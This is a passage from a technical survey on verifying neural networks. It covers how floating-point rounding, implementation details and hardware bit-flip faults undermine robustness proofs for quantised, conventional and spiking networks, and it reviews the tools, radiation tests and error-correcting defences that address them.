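| Gupta and colleagues, MILP | 50 hidden neurons, 775 weights | 6 | A continuous range of sensor readings |
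| Seong and colleagues, SMT | 20 hidden neurons, about 16,000 weights | 5 | At most 1,568 altered pictures |
| Seong and colleagues, enumeration | 512 hidden neurons, about 407,000 weights | 256 | About 1.2 million altered pictures |
| Dikmen, enumeration | 3.3 million parameters | 111 to 200 | About 7,250 altered recordings |
| Mukhoty and colleagues, sampling | 34 layers | 4 | One pixel changed by one level |

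The largest quantised network with solver-based robustness proofs has about 670,000 parameters, and its attacker could change every pixel by up to four levels. For conventional networks, the figure is 138 million, including under rules that let every input value change. Sigma-delta networks can be left out of this comparison, since their outputs don't really depend on earlier frames. Only the first row of the table combines a set of inputs too large to list with a guarantee that doesn't depend on sampling. By that standard, the largest verified spiking network has fewer than 1,000 weights, so spiking networks are roughly three orders of magnitude behind quantised ones and five behind conventional ones.

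Part of the gap exists because few people have worked on the problem. The SMT experiments used a general-purpose solver without bounds designed for spiking neurons, while Liang and colleagues had such bounds but used them only for training. An obvious next step is to combine the solver with these bounds and use branch-and-bound on undecided spikes, since a similar combination produces the best results for conventional networks. This would probably help most with short runs and small networks. Long runs would remain hard, because every undecided spike leaves the neuron's potential uncertain at the next step, and each split on a spike can double the number of cases.

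## How rounding and order of operations break proofs

The solvers for spiking networks, like most verifiers for conventional ones, model arithmetic as exact operations on real numbers. A floating-point device rounds the result of every operation, so the order of operations can change its output.

### One sum, two answers

Double precision, the 64-bit floating-point format, can store every whole number up to $2^{53}$, which is about nine quadrillion. Just above that it can store only even numbers. The number $2^{53}+1$ lies halfway between two of them, and the processor rounds it down to $2^{53}$. Adding the same three numbers in two different orders therefore gives

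$$(2^{53}+1)-2^{53}=0, \qquad (2^{53}-2^{53})+1=1.$$

The exact answer is 1. Floating-point addition is not associative, which means that grouping the terms differently can change the result. This matters for neural networks because each unit may add up hundreds or thousands of products.

Even with small numbers, the order of addition can change whether a spiking neuron fires. Suppose a neuron with a threshold of 1 receives three spikes in one time step, with weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the program adds them in that order in double precision, the total is 0.9999999999999999 and the neuron doesn't fire. If it adds 0.1 and 0.2 first, the total is exactly 1 and the neuron fires.

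In a ReLU network, which has no such jump, 32-bit rounding usually matters only for inputs close to a decision boundary. Such inputs are rare among ordinary images, but someone trying to disprove a robustness proof can search for them.

### Counterexamples to verified networks

Researchers had occasionally caught verifiers giving wrong answers on large benchmarks, but Jia and Rinard (2020) were the first to search for such errors systematically, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and verified them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on MILP. They then ran each network with five PyTorch convolution routines that compute the same formula but arrange the arithmetic differently.

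Jia and Rinard started their search from a test picture that the network classified robustly, according to the verifier. They darkened it until the verifier could only just prove robustness. Then they used the verifier to find the permitted picture on which the network was least confident, and made random changes of up to 0.0000002 to its pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. They kept any change that lowered the score of the original class.

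The search covered 320 cases, combining 32 pictures from each of the two datasets with five routines. In 82 cases, it found a misclassified picture even though the verifier had ruled out any such picture.

| Convolution routine | MNIST, of 32 | CIFAR-10, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, PyTorch default | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
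| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd routine rearranges the formula to run faster, but this makes its rounding errors larger, and it failed most often. In 18 of the 82 cases the random changes were unnecessary, because the routine already misclassified the verifier's lowest-confidence picture.

Jia and Rinard had moved every picture to the edge of what the verifier could prove, so these figures don't mean that a quarter of robustness proofs are false. An ordinary photograph is unlikely to be at that edge, but an attacker who can choose the input can move it there.

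Looser bounds give a verifier some accidental protection against false proofs. CROWN, an incomplete verifier based on bound propagation, proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST pictures robust but none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard still made it give a false proof by designing a network for the purpose. They also reject the fix of verifying a slightly larger region than needed, such as a radius of 0.1 to support a claim about 0.09999. Nobody has shown that the extra 0.00001 is enough, and a network can magnify rounding errors.

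### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) trace the problem to two meanings of "sound". A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds, though computed in floating point, contain the output that exact arithmetic would give. Practical soundness, as before, means that the bounds contain the output of the deployed network. Szász and colleagues proved that the usual ways of achieving theoretical soundness, such as interval bounds, don't guarantee practical soundness.

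The three-number sum shows why. A careful verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. If it calculates $2^{53}-2^{53}+1$ from left to right, nothing needs rounding and both bounds are 1. They contain the exact answer, so the verifier is theoretically sound. But a device that adds the 1 before subtracting outputs 0, which is outside the bounds. If the verifier had used the device's order, it would have placed $2^{53}+1$ between $2^{53}$ and $2^{53}+2$, and the final bounds of 0 and 2 would have covered both answers.

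Interval bounds do work when the verifier copies the device's calculation, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. They suit quantised networks for the same reason. If the verifier carries out the same operations in the same order, at the same precision and with compatible rounding, every value the device computes, including the output, lies between the verifier's two bounds for it. Szász and colleagues accept that the bounds hold if they follow a known, deterministic order of operations, precision and rounding rule.

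If the order of operations is unknown, the bounds have to cover every order the device might use. There are 15 ways to add four numbers in pairs and more than 34 million ways to add ten, so a verifier can't try them all for a layer with hundreds of inputs. Szász and colleagues argue that this makes practical soundness much harder to compute than theoretical soundness. A general error bound can cover all orders, but it may be very loose.

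### Networks that react to their environment

To test verifiers, Szász and colleagues built networks that behave differently depending on the numerical precision or summation order of the machine that runs them. A hidden part of the network has no effect in one deployment environment but changes the network's decisions in another. One network classified 98.11% of test inputs correctly in the first environment and 0.11% in the second. The second score is far below what random guessing would achieve, so the network was consistently switching to wrong answers.

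A customer who tested such a network only in the first environment would see nothing unusual. Szász and colleagues tried ten verifier configurations, and all ten missed two kinds of these networks.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a network like this, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often ordinarily trained networks fail. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, compared the two situations directly. The verifier under test computes a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the gap between two scores can change as the input changes. If the winning score leads by more than that limit times the distance the input is allowed to move, the decision can't change. The verifier has a machine-checked correctness proof and computes in exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors of its own.

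Murray first searched three naturally trained image classifiers for ordinary 8-bit pictures that would disprove a certificate at the usual distances, but found none. False certificates existed only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, which are far too small to matter in practice.

Murray then altered the weights of the MNIST classifier so that its rounding errors became about a million times larger, while its behaviour in exact arithmetic hardly changed. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The verifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test pictures, and the search found counterexamples to 24 of those certificates. On a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network, it disproved 370 certificates, or 7.9%. Since the search can miss counterexamples, more of the certificates may be false.

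Rounding at 32 bits seems unlikely to invalidate a robustness proof for a network that the user trained themselves, except very close to a decision boundary. It is a much more serious concern for someone who downloads a network from a stranger and relies on verification to decide whether it is safe.

### The implementation gap

Szász and colleagues' remedy needs information that verifiers normally don't get. Most verifiers read a network from an ONNX file, a standard format for moving networks between programs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that the format doesn't specify the order of arithmetic operations. Its documentation describes convolution in a single sentence, with no formula.

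Cordeiro and colleagues call the resulting problem the implementation gap. A verifier proves a rule about the network in the ONNX file, and most publications assume, without saying so, that the rule also holds for the program that runs. Developers often write the conversion to ONNX partly by hand, and nobody verifies it. The compiler and library choices described in the introduction can change the arithmetic, which can also vary from one run to the next. Parallel hardware may add partial sums in whatever order they become available, and a library may switch convolution algorithms according to the workload. Different libraries may also round functions such as the exponential differently.

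The chip a network runs on therefore does not determine its exact arithmetic. Differences between platforms are large enough to measure in ordinary use. Jia and Rinard recommend that every verifier claiming floating-point soundness state which implementations it covers. A working group in the ONNX community has started on a stricter version of the ONNX format for safety-related systems. Cordeiro and colleagues describe that work as embryonic, and would ultimately like a single programming language in which engineers both write the network and prove properties of it.

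### Integer arithmetic on edge chips

Edge chips that compute in integers avoid much of this trouble, because the order of an integer sum doesn't matter unless a partial sum overflows its register. Engineers can often rule out overflow. The product of two signed 8-bit numbers is at most 16,384 in size, and a signed 32-bit register holds numbers up to 2,147,483,647, enough for 131,071 such products. The first layer of the picture classifier in the quantised experiments adds 784 products. A signed 16-bit register can safely hold only one, because two of the largest products add up to 32,768, one more than the register's maximum.

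What happens after an overflow depends on the hardware. Many processors wrap round from the largest number to the smallest. The total may then be wrong, but it is still the same in every order. Others saturate, which means that they clamp the value at the limit, and this makes the order matter again. With signed 8-bit numbers and a ceiling of 127,

$$(100+100)-100 \to 127-100=27, \qquad (100-100)+100=100.$$

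A verifier for a saturating chip must therefore either model the exact order of additions or prove that no partial sum reaches the limit. The proof is usually easier, because ordinary interval bounds on the sum of the products' absolute values are enough.

Digital neuromorphic chips that store potentials as integers have the same advantage. If the weights in the spiking example are 7, 2 and 1 and the threshold is 10, the neuron fires regardless of the order in which the chip processes the spikes. This assumes that the chip compares the potential with the threshold only after adding all the spikes of that time step. If it checks after each spike, a neuron that receives +10 and −5 may or may not fire, depending on which the chip adds first.

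*An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, by Mistry, Saha and Biswas, uses this exactness in an encoding that reproduces the bit-precise behaviour of quantised networks on processors that support only integer arithmetic. An equally exact model of a floating-point network on a graphics card would need the summation order of whichever routine the library uses.

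Jia and Rinard propose a related trick for floating-point hardware. Suppose every activation is a multiple of $s_0$ and every weight a multiple of $s_1$. Every exact sum of products is then a multiple of $s_0s_1$. If the hardware's error is never more than $E$, and

$$s_0 s_1 > 2E,$$

rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of $s_0s_1$ recovers the exact value. With steps of 1/16 for both, the multiples are 1/256 apart, so the trick works for any summation order as long as the error stays below 1/512. This would let a verifier ignore which floating-point routine the device uses, at the cost of a coarser network.

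Integer arithmetic provides this benefit regardless of whether the network runs on an edge device. A graphics card running the same integer network benefits just as much, while many edge chips compute some or all layers in 16-bit floating point. Even a mostly integer network may convert to floating point between layers to rescale its values, which can bring back the rounding problem. An engineer has to check the whole calculation before relying on this argument.

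An exact model may also be hard to solve. Cordeiro and colleagues note that integer networks need different mathematical representations from those the leading verifiers use, and the networks verified in the experiments on quantised networks were much smaller. Integer arithmetic makes it easier to state correctly what has to be proved, but most of the difficulty of proving it remains.

### Verifying floating-point code

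If the ONNX file doesn't specify the order of operations, one solution is to verify the program instead, because the program does. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested how well existing tools can do this. They used two converters that turn a network into plain C code for microcontrollers, and assembled 912 tasks ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters.

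SoftSign, the function $x/(1+|x|)$, is a simple example. In exact arithmetic, its output always rises as $x$ rises. In 32-bit floating point, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.000003 gives about 0.93749994, so the output falls. A verifier that uses exact arithmetic would prove that the output always rises, even though this is false for the 32-bit program.

Manino and colleagues ran eight general-purpose software verifiers, mostly in their 2024 versions, and limited each to 15 minutes of processor time per task. They knew the right answer to most tasks in advance, either because they had built the task to have a known answer or, for functions of one number, because they had tried every possible 32-bit input.

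| Tool | Correct | Wrong | Timed out | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 539 | 211 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 243 | 472 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 482 | 371 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 292 | 583 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 754 | 110 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 4 | 894 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 390 | 513 |

"Other failure" covers running out of memory, unsupported functions and errors. CBMC has no timeouts in the table because it returns an error code when it runs out of time.

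Across all eight tools, 11% of the verdicts were correct and 3% were wrong. Most of the wrong verdicts were false alarms, which waste an engineer's time but don't declare a dangerous network safe. PeSCo's ten wrong verdicts were false proofs of safety. Some of the false alarms came from functions such as the exponential, whose code the tools don't normally have. When Manino and colleagues supplied that code, CBMC and Pinaka gave far fewer wrong answers on the tasks that used those functions.

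The average tool solved 42% of the tasks on single layers, where the tools did best, but less than 10% on whole networks. On 296 tasks about small control networks, CBMC solved 80 and the other seven tools solved none. The largest of these networks has two hidden layers of 256 units. Real-valued verifiers can handle networks hundreds of times larger, but their verdicts assume exact arithmetic, whereas the C code rounds. Rounding can remove a violation as well as create one. Manino and colleagues had to drop two further tasks because none of the counterexamples from real-valued verifiers violated the property in the C version.

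Progress since then has been uneven. The 2024 version of ESBMC, which the same researchers help develop, solved 162 tasks. The 2025 version solved 231 but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version solved only 114 but got none wrong.

Specialised methods have made little more progress. Murray describes FMIPVerify, which extends MILP to give sound results for floating-point networks, but its developers evaluated it on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot suggest constraint programming as another way to close the gap between theoretical and practical soundness.

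### Certificates with an allowance for rounding

Murray's own solution doesn't model each floating-point operation. It keeps the Lipschitz certificate for exact arithmetic and subtracts an allowance for rounding. Let $\hat m$ be the winning score's lead over a rival as the device computes it, $L$ the Lipschitz constant for that lead, and $\varepsilon$ the permitted distance. Let $E_{\text{input}}$ bound the rounding error in the lead at the original input, and let $E_{\text{region}}$ bound it for every input in the region. The certificate holds if, for every rival class,

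$$\hat m - L\varepsilon - E_{\text{input}} - E_{\text{region}} > 0.$$

With a lead of 2, a Lipschitz constant of 4 and a distance of 0.3, the lead can shrink by at most 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 in exact arithmetic, which leaves 0.8 for rounding error. The certificate is valid if the rounding errors at the original input and the other input add up to less than 0.8. Both errors count because the Lipschitz constant bounds only the change between exact results, and the device's result can differ from the exact one at each input.

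The allowance comes from a classical result that holds for every summation order. When a device adds $n$ products $w_ix_i$, its error is at most

$$\big((1+u)^n-1\big)\sum_i |w_i x_i|,$$

apart from a tiny term for numbers close to zero. The constant $u$ is $2^{-24}$ in 32-bit floating point and $2^{-11}$ in 16-bit. This partly answers the problem of unknown order, because an engineer doesn't need to know how a library arranges an ordinary sum. The price is some looseness. For the sum of $2^{53}$, 1 and $-2^{53}$, the formula in double precision allows an error of about 6, though the worst order is off by only 1.

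Murray tested the method on 32-bit networks. The last column adds measurements from a more precise run of the same network, which make the allowance smaller but keep it sound.

| Test set | Certified, ignoring rounding | Certified, allowing for rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
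| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

Each certificate took between 2 and 16 milliseconds on a laptop, after a one-off calculation of up to about three minutes per network. The method also rejected every certificate that Murray's earlier searches had disproved. The 32-bit mode of ERAN, an older verifier that also allows for rounding, certified almost nothing on four of the five image classifiers, because it adds a rounding allowance to every product and these allowances grow too quickly from layer to layer.

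These are the best results so far for floating-point networks of this size, but they depend on assumptions about the device. Murray ran the networks with a simple program that rounds each operation separately. The theory doesn't yet cover merged operations or special accelerator routines, and Winograd convolution doesn't compute its sums in the form the classical result assumes. The machine-checked proof covers only the mathematics, not the Python program that applies it.

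The method certified nothing in 16-bit floating point. For a sum of 784 products, the error bound is about 0.005% of the sum of the products' absolute values in 32-bit arithmetic and about 47% in 16-bit. Many accelerators multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32 bits, which would reduce the error considerably, but Murray leaves this case to future work. Until someone works it out, an edge chip that runs in 16-bit floating point is harder to certify than either a 32-bit processor or an integer-only chip.

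## Hardware faults and proofs that allow for them

A proof that uses an exact integer model or allows for rounding still assumes that the device holds the weights the verifier read. If one bit of those weights changes in memory, the device runs a different network and the proof no longer applies.

*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an 8-bit weight of 85. Devices usually store signed integers in two's complement, where the top bit counts as −128 and the other seven as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so 85 is 01010101. If the top bit flips, the device reads 11010101, which is 85 − 128 = −43, so an input that raised a score now lowers it.

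A flipped bit can change a 32-bit floating-point weight far more than an 8-bit weight. One flip in the exponent turns 0.078125 into $1.25 \times 2^{124}$, a 38-digit number, while each flip in an 8-bit weight changes it by at most 128 steps. Quantisation therefore limits the damage, and several researchers have proposed it as a defence.

### Where faults occur and how long they last

A fault model is a precise statement of which hardware errors are possible. *When Single Event Upset Meets Deep Neural Networks* (2019) names alpha particles from a chip's packaging and neutrons produced by cosmic rays as the two main causes of flipped bits at ground level. Manufacturers can reduce alpha particles by choosing cleaner packaging, but shielding does little against neutrons. Attackers can also flip bits with Rowhammer, a technique that repeatedly reads neighbouring rows of memory until charge leaks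 into the target row. Zhang and colleagues cite an attack on quantised networks that needed, on average, only one well-chosen flip.

Manufacturing defects and ageing cause permanent faults, while a particle strike usually leaves the circuit undamaged. But if the strike alters a stored weight, the weight stays wrong until it is rewritten, so the error acts like a permanent fault. An error in a membrane potential is more likely to fade. With a leak factor of 0.5, an error of 0.4 shrinks to 0.2 and then 0.1, unless it causes or prevents a spike first.

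| Location | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 85 becomes −43 | Affects every later input that uses the weight |
| Activation | 80 becomes 81 | Usually affects one input |
| Threshold | 1 falls to 0.8 | The neuron fires too easily |
| Neuron output | No spikes, or a spike at every step | The neuron ignores its input |
| Spike routing | Address 5 becomes 133 | The spike appears to come from another neuron |

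The last row needs some explanation. Many digital neuromorphic chips transmit a spike as the number, or address, of the neuron that fired. *Neuromorphic hardware design and reliability from traditional CMOS to emerging technologies* (Pavanello, Vatajelu and colleagues, 2023) describes this scheme. If the top bit of an 8-bit address flips, neuron 5 loses a spike and neuron 133 gains one.

### Proving that no bit flip breaks a rule

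Zhang and colleagues, three of whom also developed QEBVerif, built BFAVerifier, the first tool to prove that a quantised network still obeys a rule after an attacker flips bits in its weights. The proof covers every input in the region and every permitted flip. If a network has $K$ parameters of $Q$ bits each, and the attacker may flip up to $n$ bits in one of them, the number of altered networks is

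$$K\sum_{i=1}^{n}\binom{Q}{i}.$$

Flipping one bit in a network with 129,900 8-bit parameters can produce about a million altered versions, and flipping up to four bits in a single parameter can produce about 21 million. An ordinary verifier could check these versions one at a time, but BFAVerifier checks all the possible values of a weight together.

Take the weight of 85 again. Flipping one bit can produce 84, 87, 81, 93, 69, 117, 21 or −43. BFAVerifier separates the values by sign, which gives one interval from 21 to 117 and another containing only −43. It then propagates each interval through the network along with the range of inputs. Suppose the weight $w$ has a scale of 0.02 and contributes to a score

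$$y = 0.02\,w\,h + 1, \qquad 0 \le h \le 1,$$

which must stay positive. The first interval gives scores between 1 and 3.34, and the second gives scores between 0.14 and 1, so no single flip in this weight can break the rule. If $h$ could reach 2, the sign flip would allow a score of −0.72.

The first interval also contains 90 numbers that no single flip can produce. If this makes the bounds too loose, the tool cuts the interval in half and shrinks each half to fit its possible values, here 21 to 69 and 81 to 117. It can keep splitting until it checks single values.

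Any weights that remain undecided go to a MILP solver. Each possible altered value $w_i^{\,j}$ of weight $w_i$ gets a variable $\delta_i^{\,j}$ that is 0 or 1:

$$\tilde w_i = w_i + \sum_j (w_i^{\,j}-w_i)\,\delta_i^{\,j}, \qquad \sum_i\sum_j \delta_i^{\,j}=1.$$

The solver therefore searches for one altered weight and an input that together break the rule. The search for a violation remains NP-complete, because a certificate only has to include the flipped bits along with the input.

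### How well BFAVerifier works

The experiments used networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons, 4-bit or 8-bit parameters, and up to one, two or four flips in a single parameter. For the 8-bit networks, the interval stage took about 15 hours of GPU time, compared with 488 hours for checking each flip separately. For the 4-bit networks, which have fewer flips to check, it was roughly five times as fast as separate checks.

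That comparison, the only one with reported results for the largest networks, sampled up to 100 weights and 100 biases per layer. The tool proved between 95% and 99% of the sampled parameters safe, depending on the setting. This is less reassuring than it sounds, since a network is safe only if every parameter is. The results for whole networks, where any parameter could change, stop at 500 hidden neurons:

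| Networks | Tasks | Proved | Harmful flip found | Undecided after an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 300 hidden neurons | 165 | 14 | 133 | 18 |
| MNIST, 30 to 250 hidden neurons | 120 | 51 | 69 | 0 |
| MNIST, 300 or 500 hidden neurons | 720 | 612 | 20 | 88 |

Zhang and colleagues took the aircraft networks from a retrained set. In 81% of the tasks on these networks, the solver found a flight situation and a single altered parameter that together broke a rule the intact network satisfied. These rules cover wide ranges of flight situations, whereas each MNIST task covers a small neighbourhood of one image, so the aircraft networks' worse results don't show that they are inherently more fragile.

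The second row covers one setting, with 8-bit parameters, one flip and no change to the image. Its largest network, with five layers of 50 neurons, failed on all 20 images, although a network with five layers of 30 passed on all 20. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger networks resist flips better, which fits the third row but doesn't always hold. They also conclude that 4-bit networks resist flips better than 8-bit ones. The evidence is weak, because the whole-network results differed by only a few tasks in the easier settings, and in the sampled experiment the tool proved slightly more 8-bit parameters safe than 4-bit ones.

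BFAVerifier is useful because it covers a range of inputs at once. Checking a single fixed image does not require a verifier, because a program could flip each parameter bit in turn and run the network. The network with five layers of 50 neurons has about 420,000 parameter bits, so this should take a graphics card seconds.

The tool has two main limits. Its proofs cover only one altered parameter. Allowing one flipped bit in each of two weights would create about 540 billion combinations in the 129,900-parameter network, and Zhang and colleagues leave grouping them to future work. The tool also assumes that the device stores integers but converts them back to floating point before calculating. An integer-only chip rounds its activations too, so an engineer would have to combine this method with one of the exact models for quantised networks.

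### Fault injection in spiking networks

Nobody seems to have published a comparable verifier for spiking networks. Most of the evidence comes from fault injection, in which researchers introduce a fault and measure how the network's outputs change.

*SpikeFI* (Spyrou, Hamdioui and Stratigopoulos, 2024) simulated 189,956 single faults in two networks. One recognises handwritten digits recorded by an event camera, with 97.8% accuracy, and the other recognises 11 hand and arm gestures, with 86.4% accuracy. About 63,000 of the faults made a neuron dead or permanently active, about 56,000 changed a neuron's threshold or one of its time constants, and about 71,000 altered a connection between the last two layers. The simulations took about three and a half days.

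Always-firing neurons did by far the most harm. The digit network picks the class whose output neuron fires most often, so if one output neuron fires at every step, the network always picks its class and accuracy falls to about 10%. A dead output neuron makes the network miss only that neuron's digit. Faults of either kind had no effect in the digit network's first two layers, and only 2% of neurons in its third layer were critical. The gesture network was also vulnerable in its first layer.

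Changes to thresholds and time constants had a noticeable effect only in the output layer. The digit network tolerated a threshold as low as about 40% of its normal value, but even small changes degraded the gesture network. Flipping the top bits of a weight had the largest effect, as in a conventional network, although in the digit network even the lowest bit was critical for many connections.

SpikeFI lets users choose how much accuracy loss makes a fault "critical". *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) is stricter and counts a fault as critical if it makes the network misclassify even one test sample that it previously classified correctly. A significant portion of faults were still benign, and always-firing neurons again did more harm than dead ones. An attacker who can tamper with a chip's design could use such a simulation to choose the most damaging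 neuron. Both definitions depend on a test set, so a "benign" fault may still cause errors on other inputs.

Solvers could extend these results to every input in a region. In the two-neuron example from the solver experiments, the rule was that the second neuron must stay silent. If the first neuron is dead, the solver sets $a_1=a_2=a_3=0$, and the rule holds for every input. If it always fires, $a_1=1$ pushes the second neuron to its threshold at once, and the rule fails for every input. Each fault settles three of the six firing decisions, so the faulty network is easier to verify than the intact one. Checking both faults in each neuron of a 1,000-neuron network would take 2,000 such checks. Flipped weights would need intervals or extra variables like those in BFAVerifier. However, solvers can barely handle even intact spiking networks of useful size.

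### Radiation tests on real chips

Fault simulations cover only the faults the programmer thought of. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) points out that changing weights and activations in software cannot reproduce a flipped bit in a program counter, which makes the chip execute the wrong instruction. A particle beam can cause such faults, and can expose a chip in days to the radiation it would naturally receive over millions of years.

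In *High Energy and Thermal Neutrons Sensitivity of Google Tensor Processing Units* (2022), Rech Junior, Malde and colleagues put Google's Coral, an edge accelerator that computes in 8-bit integers, in a neutron beam for 241 hours. The same exposure would take about 30 million years at sea level. When the beam corrupted a convolution, usually only one number in the output was wrong, and in 91% of cases it was off by exactly 1, such as 81 instead of 80. The larger errors were powers of two, as expected from a single flipped bit. Earlier tests on graphics cards had found larger errors that usually affected several numbers at once, so the edge chip compares well with conventional hardware on this point.

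Most of these errors did not change the network's decision. The share that did was 0.06% and 0.11% for two image classifiers, but 4.73% for MobileDet, a network that locates objects in a picture. At the measured rates, one Coral running MobileDet continuously at sea level would make a serious error of this kind about every 3,400 years, and a million of them would together make one about every 30 hours. The beam also caused crashes and hangs, which a proof about the network's output doesn't cover.

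Tests on neuromorphic hardware are fewer and smaller. In *The Impact of Proton-Induced Single Events on Image Classification*, Brewer (2019) exposed IBM's TrueNorth to protons while it classified images. Despite many hidden errors, overall accuracy did not change, but the balance between false positives and false negatives did. Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed this, and the balance may matter more than overall accuracy for an alarm or a medical device.

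Nijsink, Endres Forlin and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test in *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons*. They programmed ODIN, an open-source spiking processor, into a reconfigurable chip whose configuration memory resists radiation, so that upsets would occur in the processor's own data. ODIN classified MNIST digits with about 82% accuracy. Accuracy stayed stable in runs of about 20 minutes under the neutron beam, but suddenly collapsed in two of six runs of about four hours.

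The stable runs are weaker evidence of tolerance than they seem. Nijsink and colleagues counted 492 flipped bits in the weight memory during the short runs without learning, but the task used only 10,240 of the 262,144 bits. About 19 of the flips would therefore have hit bits the task used, or roughly one in each of the 21 runs.

Nijsink and colleagues used the measured flip rate to simulate much longer exposures, but their model does not fully explain the abrupt collapses. They suspect faults outside the weight memory, so a proof that covered every weight flip might not have covered the faults that caused the collapses.

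Other chips may behave differently. *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (2026) reports that direct demonstrations of fault attacks on manufactured neuromorphic chips are still limited. Mixed-signal chips need a fault model that distinguishes faults from normal variation in their analogue circuits.

### Do spiking networks tolerate faults by nature?

The brain's resilience is weak evidence that spiking networks tolerate faults, because the brain repairs and reorganises itself, while most deployed networks keep fixed weights. Spyrou and colleagues nevertheless attribute a large degree of inherent fault tolerance to spiking networks because they resemble the brain. Pavanello and colleagues make a similar comparison, noting that people lose about 50,000 neurons a day and can still think and learn.

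Pavanello and colleagues offer better support with a direct comparison of conventional and spiking networks, each with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and ten outputs. They made one in every 10,000 bits of the 8-bit weights faulty, or about 64 bits in total. At maximum accuracy, the relative accuracy loss was 20% for the conventional network, 14.6% for a spiking network converted from a conventional one, and 9.3% for a spiking network trained directly by backpropagation. A third spiking network, trained with a local learning rule inspired by biology, lost 5.4%, but its accuracy before the faults was only 87%, compared with 98% for the conventional network.

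Most of the difference disappeared when the comparison was at 90% accuracy. The losses were 4.4% for the conventional network, 4.0% and 3.3% for the converted and directly trained spiking networks, and 6.5% for the network with the local rule. The conventional network also used sigmoid units, which modern networks have mostly replaced with ReLUs. Pavanello and colleagues say that further comparisons are needed.

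Spiking networks could plausibly be somewhat more tolerant of faults because a spiking neuron sends at most one spike per time step. A faulty neuron can therefore change the next neuron's potential by no more than the connecting weight at each step, whereas a faulty floating-point unit could output an enormous number. But quantised networks have a similar safeguard, because their activations are clamped. Most errors hardly affected the two classifiers on the Coral, which were not spiking networks.

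Spiking hardware also adds a weak point in the routing of spikes. In one accelerator that Pavanello and colleagues describe, routing errors did much more damage than errors in the weights or in the neurons' calculations. Simulations that alter only weights and neurons would miss routing errors. The evidence indicates that many random faults leave a spiking network's average accuracy almost unchanged, but the network still needs protection because a single output neuron that always fires can make it useless.

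### Learning around faults

A network that keeps learning can sometimes compensate for damage. When Spyrou and colleagues inserted up to 100 faults into the digit network before training it, it still reached its normal accuracy. Nijsink and colleagues let ODIN adjust its weights while running. In their simulations of long exposures, learning tended to slow the decline in accuracy and sometimes partly reversed it. The benefit was small, however, when the network was tested after every 20 simulated hours, and both collapses under the beam happened with learning switched on.

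Each time a network learns, its weights change, so a proof about the original weights no longer applies even if no fault occurs. The verifier would have to cover every set of weights that the learning rule could reach, or check each new set before the device used it. Neither seems practical for spiking networks at present. An engineer who needs a proof would do better to restore the old weights than to let the network learn new ones.

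### Error-correcting memory and run-time checks

Fault injection, beam tests and proofs each leave different cases unchecked. SpikeFI can try a fault in every neuron, but only on recorded inputs. The beam produced faults that nobody had modelled, but it hit only a small random sample of ODIN's memory. BFAVerifier covers every input in a region and every flip in its fault model, but nothing outside that model. Beam tests are therefore a good way to check whether the fault model behind a proof is realistic, and hardware protection can make a simple fault model accurate.

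Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data. A common scheme adds eight check bits to every 64-bit word, which can hold eight 8-bit weights. This is enough to correct any single flipped bit and detect any two. As long as no word collects two flips before the memory corrects it, the network always receives its original weights, and the original proof still applies. The device has to read and correct the whole memory regularly, because flips in rarely used words could otherwise accumulate. Zhang and colleagues describe error correction as effective against bit-flip attacks, but add that no existing defence guarantees complete protection. The Coral's input buffers have no error correction, so flips there are not corrected.

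Storing three copies of each value and taking a majority vote is simpler, but it would increase ODIN's memory from 36 to 108 kilobytes, whereas the circuits for learning add 21% more logic and no memory. BFAVerifier could reduce the extra memory by identifying which weights need protection. On the aircraft networks, it proved between 98.0% and 99.9% of the parameters safe on average, depending on the rule. Protecting the rest would preserve the guarantee against a fault in any one parameter, but not against simultaneous faults in two parameters that are safe individually.

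Calculations need their own checks, since correct weights can still produce a wrong sum. For a layer that computes $y_i=\sum_j w_{ij}x_j$, the device can store the sum of each column of weights in advance and test whether

$$\sum_i y_i=\sum_j\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\Big)x_j.$$

If a weight changes from 85 to −43 and its input is 1, the left side falls by 128 and the test fails. If the input is 0, the test passes, but the fault hasn't affected the output either. In integer arithmetic without overflow, the two sides must agree exactly, provided the device compares them before rounding and clamping. In floating point, the test needs a tolerance, so it can miss small errors. In either case, the test misses two errors that cancel each other.

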